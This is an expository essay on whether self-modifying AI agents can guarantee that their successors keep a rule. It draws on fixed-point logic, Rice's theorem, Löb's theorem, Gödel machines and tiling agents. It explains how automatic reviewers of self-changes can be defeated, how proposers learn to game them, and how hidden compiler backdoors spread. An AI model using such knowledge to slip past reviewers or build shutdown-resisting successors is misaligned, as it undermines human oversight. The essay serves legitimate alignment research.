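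*The good agents form a self-supporting set.* Suppose x is good. Then x obeys B, because x alone is a line starting at x. Now suppose x builds y, and take any finite line starting at y. Putting x in front of it gives a line starting at x, so everyone in it obeys B. Hence y is good.

*Every member of a self-supporting set is good.* Let x belong to a self-supporting set X, and take any finite line starting at x. Members of X build only members of X, so every agent in the line is in X. Every member of X obeys B, so every agent in the line does too.

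So the good agents form a self-supporting set that contains every other self-supporting set, which makes it the greatest solution. The same fact is familiar in the modal μ-calculus, a logic computer scientists use to check how programs behave. D'Agostino and Lenzi write the greatest solution of "φ holds here, and X holds at every successor" as an operator meaning that φ holds at every descendant.

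The result also implies that an agent is good exactly when it obeys all of the rules R₀, R₁, R₂, … that the clause replaced, since Rₙ covers the n generations after the agent's own.

The least solution is the set W of good agents from which no endless line starts. W solves the equation because x is in W exactly when x obeys B and all its successors are in W. Suppose some solution X left out an agent x in W. Since x obeys B, the equation implies that x builds some agent y outside X. But y is also in W, so y builds another agent outside X, and so on for ever. This gives an endless line starting at x, which contradicts x being in W. So every solution contains W, and W is the least. *From μ-Calculus to Alternating Tree Automata using Parity Games* (2016) proves the corresponding fact about graphs, that the least solution of "X holds at every successor" is the set of points from which all paths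 are finite.

### Which solution a designer should choose

Someone who writes an inheritance clause almost certainly means the greatest solution. Under the least solution, no agent that would accept its own equal can qualify, because accepting an equal allows an endless line. A countdown agent that starts at a million would qualify and could have a million generations of obedient descendants, but Copier would not. Yet the clause doesn't limit the number of generations, and nobody in Copier's line ever breaks B, so excluding Copier is hard to justify.

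The two intermediate solutions are even harder to justify. One includes Copier and excludes the Heirs, and the other does the reverse. The only relevant difference between Copier and the Heirs is that the Heirs are not identical to one another, and the clause doesn't mention this.

The best case for the least solution is that all its members have proofs that end. In van Glabbeek's *Coinductive Validity*, the members of a least solution are those with a well-founded proof, one in which every path back through the premises ends. A greatest solution also admits members whose proofs never end. An example is "Copier carries the rule because its successor does, because its successor does…", which may well sound like no reason at all.

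We can show that Copier belongs to the greatest solution without writing out the endless proof. It is enough to check that the set containing only Copier is self-supporting, which means checking that Copier obeys B and builds only Copier. Mathematicians call this proof by coinduction. It resembles assuming the conclusion, and *Coinduction* (2015) observes that people usually don't trust it in the way they trust induction. Van Glabbeek's version prevents empty circular arguments by letting one assume the claims to be proved but requiring that each be derived by at least one real step. Here that step is checking Copier's own conduct and its list of successors. The same method works for the numbered line X₀, X₁, X₂, … built with the recursion theorem. Its members all take the chocolate and accept only other members, so they form a self-supporting set and all of them are good.

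A designer needs to state which solution is meant, because readers of a circular definition tend to assume the least one. For example, "0 is a natural number, and n + 1 is a natural number if n is" defines the natural numbers only if we add that nothing else is a natural number. If we read the inheritance clause the same way, Copier would fail it.

Defining violations instead of compliance avoids the problem. An agent is tainted if it breaks B or builds a tainted agent. In the least solution of this definition, every tainted agent either breaks B or has a descendant that does. Rogue is tainted because it breaks B, Lax is tainted because it builds Rogue, and no other agent is tainted. The untainted agents, Solo, Copier and the Heirs, form the greatest solution of the original equation. AbdelGawad (2019), in *Induction, Coinduction, and Fixed Points*, explains that the complement of a greatest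 solution is always the least solution of the "dual" condition, which we get by negating the original condition and everything it refers to. AbdelGawad also repeats a rule of thumb that something belongs to a greatest solution as long as there is no good finite reason for it not to.

For the inheritance clause, if x is not good, the finite reason is a line x, x₁, …, xₙ ending in an agent xₙ that breaks B, so the breach occurs at a definite generation. In a comment on *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, cousin_it counts such breaches in steps. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. (Duties that someone in the line must eventually perform have no such finite breach, and a later section deals with them.) Anyone who has found such a line can show it to others as evidence, unless the last program breaks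 B by running for ever on the chocolate question, because watching it run will never establish that it won't answer.

### Rules that no set of agents satisfies

Some clauses have no solution at all. Suppose a designer gives an agent a special rule that should stop with that agent and writes "obey B, and build only agents that lack this rule". Let Q(x) stand for "x carries this rule" on the behavioural reading. Then

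Q(x) if and only if x obeys B, and Q(y) is false for every y that x builds.

For Copier, this becomes "Q(Copier) if and only if not Q(Copier)". If Copier carries the rule, it builds an agent that carries it, which the rule forbids. If Copier doesn't carry the rule, it obeys B and builds only agents that lack the rule, so it meets all the conditions for carrying the rule.

The word "lack" causes the problem because it negates the rule's reference to itself. Adding agents to the list of those that carry the rule disqualifies their parents, so the rechecking operator is no longer monotone and the Knaster–Tarski theorem doesn't apply. The grammar of the μ-calculus excludes such formulas. *The Constructive μ-calculus* (2026) requires the variable in a fixed-point formula to occur positively, which in ordinary logic means under an even number of negations. "Build no agent that lacks this rule"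 is therefore harmless, since it contains two negations and means the same as the original inheritance clause.

An odd number of negations can still allow a solution, though. If two agents obey B and each builds only the other, exactly one of them has Q, and it can be either. If three agents form a ring, each building only the next, there is no solution, because Q would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three agents. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) studies the general question using networks of sentences, each of which states that every sentence it points to is false. Rings with an odd number of sentences have no consistent assignment of true and false, and rings with an even number have two.

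A contradiction can also arise without a ring. In the numbered line X₀, X₁, X₂, …, each agent accepts every later member of the line. Suppose some Xᵢ has Q. Then every later agent lacks Q. But Xᵢ₊₁ builds only later agents, all of which lack Q, so Xᵢ₊₁ has it. Therefore no agent in the line can have Q. But then X₀ builds only agents that lack Q, so X₀ has it. This is Yablo's paradox with agents in place of sentences. The Heirs escape it because each builds only the next, so Q can hold for every second Heir. By a theorem of Richardson, cited in the same paper, a network has a solution if it contains no odd ring and each member points to only finitely many others. A negated clause is therefore riskiest for agents that will accept a wide range of successors.

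A designer who wants a rule to stop after one generation can use the textual reading instead. Copier contains the rule's text and builds an agent that contains it, so Copier breaks the rule. No contradiction follows, because an agent can contain a rule's text without obeying the rule.

### The revision theory

The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap treat circular definitions differently. Their theory, set out in a 1993 book, is mainly about truth, but it covers any predicate that appears in its own definition. Orilia and Varzi write in *Truth and Circular Definitions* that such a predicate comes with a rule of revision instead of a rule of application. We start with an arbitrary hypothesis about which things the predicate applies to, use the definition to revise that hypothesis, and repeat. If every starting hypothesis eventually leads to the same permanent answer about an object, that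 answer is categorical under the theory.

We revise a hypothesis for the inheritance clause by rechecking the list, so the revision rule is F. Solo is on the list after one revision, whatever we started with, and stays there. Rogue is off it after one revision and Lax after two. Copier keeps whatever status we first gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) describes the same behaviour in the sentence "this sentence is true", which stays true or untrue depending on which we first suppose. The Heirs may never settle. Each revision gives Heirₙ the status that Heirₙ₊₁ had before, so if we begin by approving only the even-numbered Heirs, the next list has only the odd-numbered ones, and the lists alternate forever.

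These verdicts match the fixed points exactly. Since F is monotone, revising any hypothesis gives a list between the one built up from nothing and the one cut down from everything. Agents in the least solution therefore get a categorical yes, and agents outside the greatest get a categorical no. Agents in the greatest solution but not the least get no categorical verdict, because revision leaves both solutions unchanged and only the greatest includes those agents.

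This is a fair description of what the equation alone determines. It is less useful as an account of the rule, because it doesn't settle whether agents that accept their equals obey it, and those are the agents for which designers want an inheritance clause. Gupta and Belnap had good reason to be cautious about truth, since people already use that concept and a philosopher can't simply decide what it means. An inheritance clause is a new rule, so its designer can adopt the chain definition.

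Revision handles the negated clause better than solving an equation does. A solution to an equation has to work for every agent at once, so Copier's presence in the family leaves Q without a solution, even for Solo. Under revision, only Copier and the Heirs are affected. Solo gets a categorical yes, Rogue a no, and Lax a yes because it builds only Rogue. Copier switches between yes and no for ever. Saul Kripke's theory of truth, the main rival to revision, also keeps the problem from spreading to every agent, by treating problematic sentences as neither true nor false.

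Revision sometimes settles more than Kripke's approach does. Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* gives an example of a predicate defined over two objects, a and b. It applies to a if it applies to either object, and to b if it applies to neither. If we first suppose that it applies to nothing, the first revision gives b alone, the second gives a alone, and further revisions change nothing. Any other starting hypothesis gives a alone after one revision. The definition therefore has a definite answer even though it contains a negation, and Gupta shows that one common version of Kripke's method does not produce that answer.

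The theory has its own drawbacks. Some revision processes must continue past all the finite stages, which requires a policy for objects whose status has not settled by then. Gupta and Belnap offer several systems with different policies. Orilia and Varzi complain that Gupta and Belnap never commit to one, and report that no set of axioms captures either of the two main systems.

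## Can a parent recognise a successor that carries the rule?

A parent can know what "good" means without knowing which programs are good. When someone proposes a successor Y, the parent X has Y's code and needs an acceptance test, a procedure for deciding whether to build Y. The test is safe if it never admits a loser, and complete if it never refuses a winner.

Safety (accepting only winners) matters more than completeness (accepting every winner). A program that says yes to chocolate is a winner exactly when its own acceptance test is safe, so a parent that accepts even one loser is itself a loser. A parent that refuses a winner only misses a suitable successor. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a test that refuses every candidate is safe and one that accepts every candidate is complete.

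### Accepting nobody, or only copies

Solo, from the previous section, refuses every successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* lists this as the simplest way to win but dismisses it as too restrictive. Solo can never delegate a task or hand over to something better.

A slightly looser test accepts Y only if Y's source code is identical to X's. Copier uses this test, which is safe because every copy takes the chocolate and accepts only further copies. But Copier refuses a version of itself with one variable renamed, even though that version is also a winner.

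Game theorists studied the same test much earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each submits a program to make the decision, and the programs can read each other's text. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching, so Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs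 a program equilibrium.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea of cooperating only with exact copies of oneself to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), and describes such cooperation as brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a comment in the code is enough to break it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call a program that cooperates this way CliqueBot. They note that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if their programmers had used different schemes for coding programs as numbers, and they compare a population of such agents to a war between incompatible cliques.

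The parallel with succession is close but not exact. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can choose to submit the matching program and has a reason to do so, but a proposed successor makes no choice, so all the test does is filter out everything that isn't a copy.

We can relax the test a little without losing safety. X could strip out comments and standardise variable names before comparing, so that Copier would accept its renamed version. X could also carry a list of approved programs. Barasz and colleagues consider such a list for the Prisoner's Dilemma and object that all the relevant reasoning then has to happen outside the system. The same objection applies here, because somebody has to establish that every program on the list is a winner. The list also doesn't cover programs that nobody thought of in advance.

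Identical code guarantees identical behaviour only if the inputs are the same. Tennenholtz proves a more general theorem using programs with identical text that check which player they belong to and act accordingly. In the chocolate game a program receives only the question, so it can't check which player it belongs to. A real agent may also have a memory, so a parent that builds a copy with a different memory needs some reason to think the copy will obey the rule whatever its memory contains.

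### The argument from copying

Some people think inheritance will be fairly easy for artificial agents because copying is so easy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to be neutral about when shutdown comes, so that they won't give up anything to delay it. Thornley concedes that the proposal alone doesn't guarantee that these agents won't build successors that resist shutdown. But Thornley argues that an agent can make a perfect copy of itself by copying a long list of parameters, and the copy will be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, and the parent would then have the problem of getting the new agent to do what the parent wants. Thornley adds that neutral agents won't give up anything to hide what they are building, so people will probably notice.

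This is a good argument about agents that multiply by copying themselves, but it is weaker for the cases that made an inheritance clause seem necessary. Many of the subagents that Armstrong worries about could be simple programs with one narrow job, and writing a simple program requires no training. An agent might also run a copy of its own parameters with different instructions. Copying preserves faults as well as obedience. And when a successor is meant to improve on its parent, the parent has to judge something that isn't a copy.

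### Looking for the rule's text

Agent X, built earlier with the recursion theorem, uses a looser test and accepts any program whose text contains X's own. This test makes X a loser, because X will accept a program Y that stores X's text inside quotation marks, never uses it, and refuses chocolate. X therefore obeys its clause on the textual reading but breaks it on the behavioural one. The test is also incomplete, because it rejects every winner whose text does not contain X's.

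Requiring Y to run X's text doesn't help much, because Y could run it on each question and then reverse the answer, or follow it on every question except one. To rule this out, X would have to establish that nothing else in Y interferes with that text, which depends on what Y does.

One textual test avoids the problem of interference. Members of the numbered line X₀, X₁, X₂, … accept only successors that consist of the common core with a number filled in. A number can't overrule the core, so the test is safe, but it is also very narrow.

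### A trait that appears in no source text

A line of programs can also pass on a trait that none of their source code contains. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example before a harmful one. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can execute. The C compiler is written in C, so each version translates the source code of the next.

Suppose a compiler's developers want C programmers to be able to write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so they have to write the number 11 into the source code once and build a new compiler. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, and the new compiler will translate it correctly. From then on, each compiler in the line translates `\v` as 11 because the previous one did, although the number is no longer in the source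 code.

Thompson then describes a hidden flaw that spreads in the same way. An altered compiler inserts the flaw into another program and, using the technique behind quines, copies the alteration into every new compiler it builds. After building one such compiler, the author can delete the alteration from the source. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

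The chocolate game avoids this problem because X receives Y's complete code and the game's rules fix how that code runs. In practice, even the strict same-source test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because a parent and successor with identical source code could behave differently if different compilers built them. A parent could compare the machine instructions instead, but Thompson notes that someone could plant the same kind of flaw at a lower level, even in the hardware's microcode, where it is harder to find.

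### Rice's theorem

If the text can mislead in both directions, X should test for the behaviour itself. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation limits such tests when the property being tested meets two conditions.

- The property depends only on what a program does. If two programs respond in the same way to every input, either both have the property or neither does.
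- Some programs have the property and some don't.

**Rice's theorem.** For any such property, no procedure that always halts can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Being a winner meets both conditions. If two programs respond to every question in the same way, either both take the chocolate or neither does, and they accept the same successors, so either both win or both lose. And Solo wins while Rogue loses. So no acceptance test that always gives an answer can be both safe and complete. (Giving every program an oracle for provability, as the original game does, doesn't change this. A theorem of the same form holds for programs with the oracle.)

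*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to self-modification. It argues that even if we know a program has some safety property now, no general procedure can decide whether the program will still have it after its next change to itself. This is a serious problem for a property like "says yes to chocolate", which a program can have while its successor lacks it. The inheritance clause avoids this problem on the behavioural reading, because if X carries the rule, then by definition everything X builds carries it too. The hard part is finding out whether X carries the rule.

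### A candidate that does the opposite

Rice's theorem doesn't identify the programs that a given test will get wrong, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs one. The paper studies systems that propose changes to themselves and apply a change only if an automatic reviewer approves it. The reviewer is a procedure V that takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always halts with 1 for "approve" or 0 for "reject". Each program p has a score J(p), which in the simplest case is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if p outputs anything else or runs for ever. The candidate q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p).

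By their Theorem 1, no V can approve exactly the improvements. To prove this, let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on p and q's own code, then outputs 0 if V approved and 1 if V rejected.

1. If V approves q, then q outputs 0. So J(q) = 0, and V has approved a program that is no improvement.
2. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. So J(q) = 1, and V has rejected an improvement.

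Moser and colleagues say that the tools are old and that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. They have checked their three theorems in the proof language Lean. The useful addition is the candidate, which is good if and only if the reviewer rejects it. They see it as an extreme form of what happens in practice when whatever proposes the changes learns to predict the reviewer and works towards its approval.

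They also observe that the proof works for any two behaviours, one better than the other, as long as the score depends only on what a program does. This lets us move the argument to the chocolate game and choose the better behaviour to suit our question. Let X be any winner that answers yes or no to every proposed successor, and consider this program:

```
Agent Contrary, on receiving a question q:
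  1. Let me be the source code of Contrary.
  2. Run X on me, as a proposed successor.
  3. If X said yes, say no to q.
     If X said no, answer q exactly as X would.
```

If X accepted Contrary, Contrary would refuse chocolate, and X would have accepted a loser. But X is a winner, so X must reject Contrary. Because X rejects it, Contrary always reaches the last line, so X has rejected a program that answers every question exactly as X would.

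Every winner that always answers therefore fails to recognise some of its equals. Padding Contrary with instructions that do nothing gives infinitely many such programs. X loses little by rejecting them, since it may be able to build a copy of itself instead, and Contrary has no use except to prove this point. The result is about the worst case, and Moser and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful tests for restricted kinds of program.

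### Coins, secrets and searches

Letting V flip coins doesn't help. Suppose V must halt however the coins land, and must approve each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. Moser and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that no such V exists. Since V halts on every sequence of flips, it has only finitely many different runs on a given pair of programs. An ordinary program can simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a reviewer that uses no coins and never makes a mistake, which Theorem 1 rules out.

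A designer could instead keep the reviewer's code secret so that a proposer can't follow the recipe for the bad candidate. But that candidate still exists, so any guarantee that covers all programs is still false. A proposer that sees which candidates pass can also gradually learn to predict the reviewer. A reviewer that remembers earlier cases fails too, because for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it.

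The theorems do not cover a reviewer that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure that always halts. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. That seems sensible, though the mathematics does not imply that people would do better, and someone would have to be available in every generation.

A parent needs only one good successor, so it may not have to judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues consider a search procedure that receives the current program and the code of a generator, which produces an endless list of proposals. The search must always halt, and it must either return an improvement from the list or correctly report that the list contains none. They state in Theorem 2 that no search procedure can do this for every generator.

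In the chocolate game, the proof uses a list in which every program except the first is Rogue. The first program refuses all successors. It runs the parent's search on that list, then refuses chocolate if the search chose the first program and takes chocolate otherwise. The recursion theorem allows the generator to put its own code into this program.

- If the search chooses the first program, that program refuses chocolate.
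- If the search chooses Rogue, it has chosen a loser.
- If the search reports that there is no winner, it is wrong, because the first program takes the chocolate and accepts nobody.

Reading the generator's code doesn't help the search. But the theorem holds only if the search must choose from the list. A parent allowed to write its own successor can ignore the list and build a winner it already knows, such as Solo.

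### What time limits can restore

These failures depend on programs having unlimited running time, so Moser and colleagues also consider a search with limits. It considers only the first B proposals, gives the generator a limited time to produce each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps, treating any that takes longer as having failed. They show in Theorem 3 that a search under these limits can always halt, return only improvements, and find one whenever one exists, by trying every candidate. These guarantees are relative to the limits, so a candidate that would have given the right answer at step T + 1 counts as a failure. The limits needn't be fixed in advance, provided the search can compute them from its inputs.

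The contrary candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search runs candidates for up to T steps each and does other work, so it takes more than T steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

X can check Y's answer to the chocolate question this way, but Y's choice of successors is much harder to check. X would have to run Y on every program up to some length, and in each run Y might be doing the same kind of check. If Y is X's equal, their checks should take the same time, but X's check includes a complete run of Y's plus other work, so it must take longer. A parent that relies only on simulation can therefore check successors that decide faster than it does, but not its equals. Each generation would need a tighter time limit than the last, and the line would eventually run out of time, like the countdown agents of the previous section.

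Time limits also have a cost that builds up over generations. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues describe a chain of programs in which every step looks like an improvement and is actually a loss. There are 2k tasks, and the correct answer to each is 1. The measured score counts the correct answers a program gives within T steps, and the true score counts all its correct answers. Program number i answers i tasks correctly at once, answers i tasks wrongly, and answers the remaining 2k − 2i correctly after waiting for T + 1 steps. With six tasks, so that k = 3, the chain looks like this:

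| Program | Quick correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the measured score rises from 0 to k over the chain, while the true score falls from 2k to k. At each step, the new program answers one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. The reviewer approves every step and makes no mistakes by its own measure. No program in the chain refers to itself or exploits the reviewer. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

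The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a system which revises how it improves itself may also relax its criteria for accepting changes, so people have to recheck any guarantee they had established for the earlier version. An inheritance clause is supposed to make this rechecking unnecessary, because a successor with laxer criteria doesn't carry the rule. But the clause only helps if the parent can recognise such a successor.

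### Judging only programs one can understand

The usual reply to these impossibility results is that nobody needs a test that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes this reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued from Rice's theorem that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. It compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers routinely work out what particular programs will do, and they can write programs to make this easier. Someone in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of languages such as Coq, which accept only programs that are certain to halt.

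Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, in which case predicting the machine would require predicting those programs. CSER answers that designers could build a machine that doesn't do this. A parent choosing a successor is well placed to follow this advice, because it can refuse whatever it doesn't understand. Contrary would be among the first things it refused, and it would lose nothing by doing so.

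Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turn the reply into a method of construction. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some chosen standard. But designers can build infinitely many aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build alignment into a system's architecture rather than try to establish it afterwards.

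Such operations are easy to find for the chocolate game. If U and V are winners, so is the program that takes the chocolate and accepts whatever U or V accepts, and so is the program that takes the chocolate and accepts only U and V. A parent can recognise programs made in these ways by their form. This is again a test on text, but now the form guarantees the behaviour. The test rejects every winner that isn't made from the approved parts.

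A more flexible approach lets Y have any form but requires a proof that Y is a winner. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends, so X can do it however complicated Y is. If the theory is sound, the test is safe. Moser and colleagues call such changes proof-carrying updates, and their main example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help.

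However, some winners have no such proof. Take any program p, and let Wₚ be an agent that says yes to chocolate and rejects every successor except possibly Rogue. When someone proposes Rogue, Wₚ runs p and says yes if p ever halts. So Wₚ is a winner exactly when p runs for ever. Suppose every winner had a proof in some sound theory. We could then find out whether any given p halts by running p while searching for a proof that Wₚ is a winner, because either p would halt or the search would find a proof. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

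The argument applies to any safe test that searches for something a machine can check, even if the search may never end. Such a test must miss infinitely many winners, because if it missed only finitely many, a designer could add them to a list of approved programs and get a test that missed none. Moser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pairs of old and new programs under their score J, since confirming an improvement can require confirming that the old program never halts.

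Most of the agents Wₚ are no great loss, because hardly anyone needs a successor that might one day accept Rogue. Whether the test's omissions are tolerable depends on which other winners it misses, and one of these is the parent itself. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* notes that the program that accepts Y if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner will not accept a copy of itself.

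## Why a parent cannot prove that its equal will obey

Let Prover be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if the theory T proves that Y is good under the chain definition. T can be Peano arithmetic or any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can list.

If T is sound, Prover is a winner, because any Y it accepts really is good, so every agent from Y onwards takes the chocolate.

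Prover also accepts many successors unlike itself, including Solo, Copier and the numbered agents X₀, X₁, X₂, …, because the earlier arguments that they are good also work in T. However, it does not accept itself as a successor.

### Why Prover rejects its own copies

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* mentions only "Goedelian reasons" why T does not prove that Prover is good, but *Working through a small tiling result* derives a contradiction in a few steps from the assumption that T proves this.

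1. T proves that Prover is good. This is the supposition.
2. T proves that a good agent accepts only good agents, which follows easily from the chain definition.
3. T proves that Prover accepts every Y for which □(Y is good) holds, because this is what Prover's code does.
4. So, for every program Y, T proves "if it is provable that Y is good, then Y is good".

Now let Y be Rogue, which refuses chocolate. By step 4, T proves "if it is provable that Rogue is good, then Rogue is good". If T is sound, this statement is true, because T then has no proof that Rogue is good. But Löb's theorem states that whenever T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", T also proves φ. So T proves that Rogue is good. T also proves that Rogue is not good, since running Rogue once on the chocolate question shows this. T is therefore inconsistent. If T is consistent, the supposition was wrong, and Prover rejects itself.

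This argument applies to any program that, provably in T, accepts everything Prover accepts, even if its text differs from Prover's. Prover must therefore reject a version of itself in another programming language, a version with a faster proof search, and a version with a few extra programs on an approved list. It can accept Solo and Copier because their rules for accepting successors are much stricter than its own.

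### The diagonal lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself, much as the recursion theorem lets a program use its own code. The notation ⌜ψ⌝ stands for the code number of the sentence ψ.

**Diagonal lemma.** For every formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence ψ such that T proves

ψ if and only if F(⌜ψ⌝).

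The proof follows that of Kleene's theorem closely.

1. Let d be the function that takes the code number *n* of a formula A(x), fills the gap x with *n* itself, and returns the code number of the resulting sentence A(*n*). A computer can do this, so arithmetic can express it.
2. Let G(x) be the formula F(d(x)), and let *g* be its code number.
3. Let ψ be the sentence G(*g*).
4. By the definition of G, ψ amounts to F(d(*g*)). By the definition of d, d(*g*) is the code number of G(*g*), which is ψ. T can check this calculation, so it proves that ψ holds if and only if F(⌜ψ⌝) does.

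S(t, t) in the construction for programs corresponds to d here, the program p to G, and e = S(p, p) to ψ. If F(x) is "x is the code of a sentence that T does not prove", then ψ is the sentence Gödel used to prove his first incompleteness theorem.

### Löb's theorem

In the early 1950s the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability can be proved. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can, and his answer contained the more general theorem.

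The proof needs three facts about □, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories of the usual kind.

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Given an actual proof, T can verify that it is one.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ. Two proofs joined end to end, with one more step, make a third.
- (c) T proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of T.

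**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In the proof, every line is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | (a), from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | (b), from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | (b), from line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | (c) |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 1 |
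| 9 | ψ | lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □ψ | (a), from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

In words, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ, and the proof uses the assumption only at line 8. If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is another way to assert that T is consistent.

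For each number *n*, T proves "if *n* codes a proof of φ, then φ". If *n* does code such a proof, T proves φ by the same steps, and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. But unless T already proves φ, it has no single proof that covers every *n* at once. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that the theorem depends on compressing these infinitely many cases into a proof of fixed length, and notes that it does not apply to a family of proofs with one member for each length. A parent seems to need the single proof, because it has to approve Y before anyone has proposed a successor to Y.

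### Gödel machines and their relatives

The obstacle first attracted attention in designs more ambitious than the chocolate game. Most of them are modeled on the Gödel machine, which *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine starts with a program *p* that contains one routine that deals with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever its designers know about the environment, and *p* itself. Such a self-description is possible for the same reason that a quine, a program that prints its own source code, is possible.

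The search routine generates new programs together with attempted proofs until it proves a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new program now has higher utility than leaving *p* as it is. The machine then switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the search routine. Schmidhuber argues that such a proof automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, so that all possible "meta-levels" collapse into one. This would give an inheritance clause what it needs, if the machine can find the proof when the new program will also make its choices by finding proofs.

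Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) where the attempt breaks down. Their parent A₁ wants to build an offspring A₀, and both act only on proofs in T. Let safe(b) mean that if someone takes action b, then either the goal is achieved or nothing important happens. By reading A₀'s code, A₁ can prove:

- for every action b, A₀ takes b only if □safe(b).

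Before building A₀, it needs to prove:

- for every action b, A₀ takes b only if safe(b).

To get from the first statement to the second, T would have to prove "if □safe(b), then safe(b)" for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove safe(b) for every b, including actions that wreck the goal. So A₁ can prove that its offspring will follow the same procedure it does, but not that the offspring will act safely.

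A₁ could avoid the problem by working out which actions A₀ will take and checking each one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't want to rely on this, because a parent gains little from a supposedly cleverer offspring if it can predict everything that offspring will do. The parent instead has to reason about all possible actions together. LessWrong's topic index describes the missing trust as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true, and calls the inability to form it the Löbian obstacle.

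### Suggesters and verifiers

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), put the same step into a model with probabilities and expected utilities. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester that its designers don't fully trust. After each observation, the suggester may propose an action together with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

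Suppose the proposed action would replace the agent with a new suggester–verifier agent with its own suggester, fallback policy and theory T′. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the old agent can prove how the replacement would affect its expected utility, given the new agent's behavior. They also assume it can prove that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one. The old agent then only has to show that the new agent will do at least as well as the new fallback policy.

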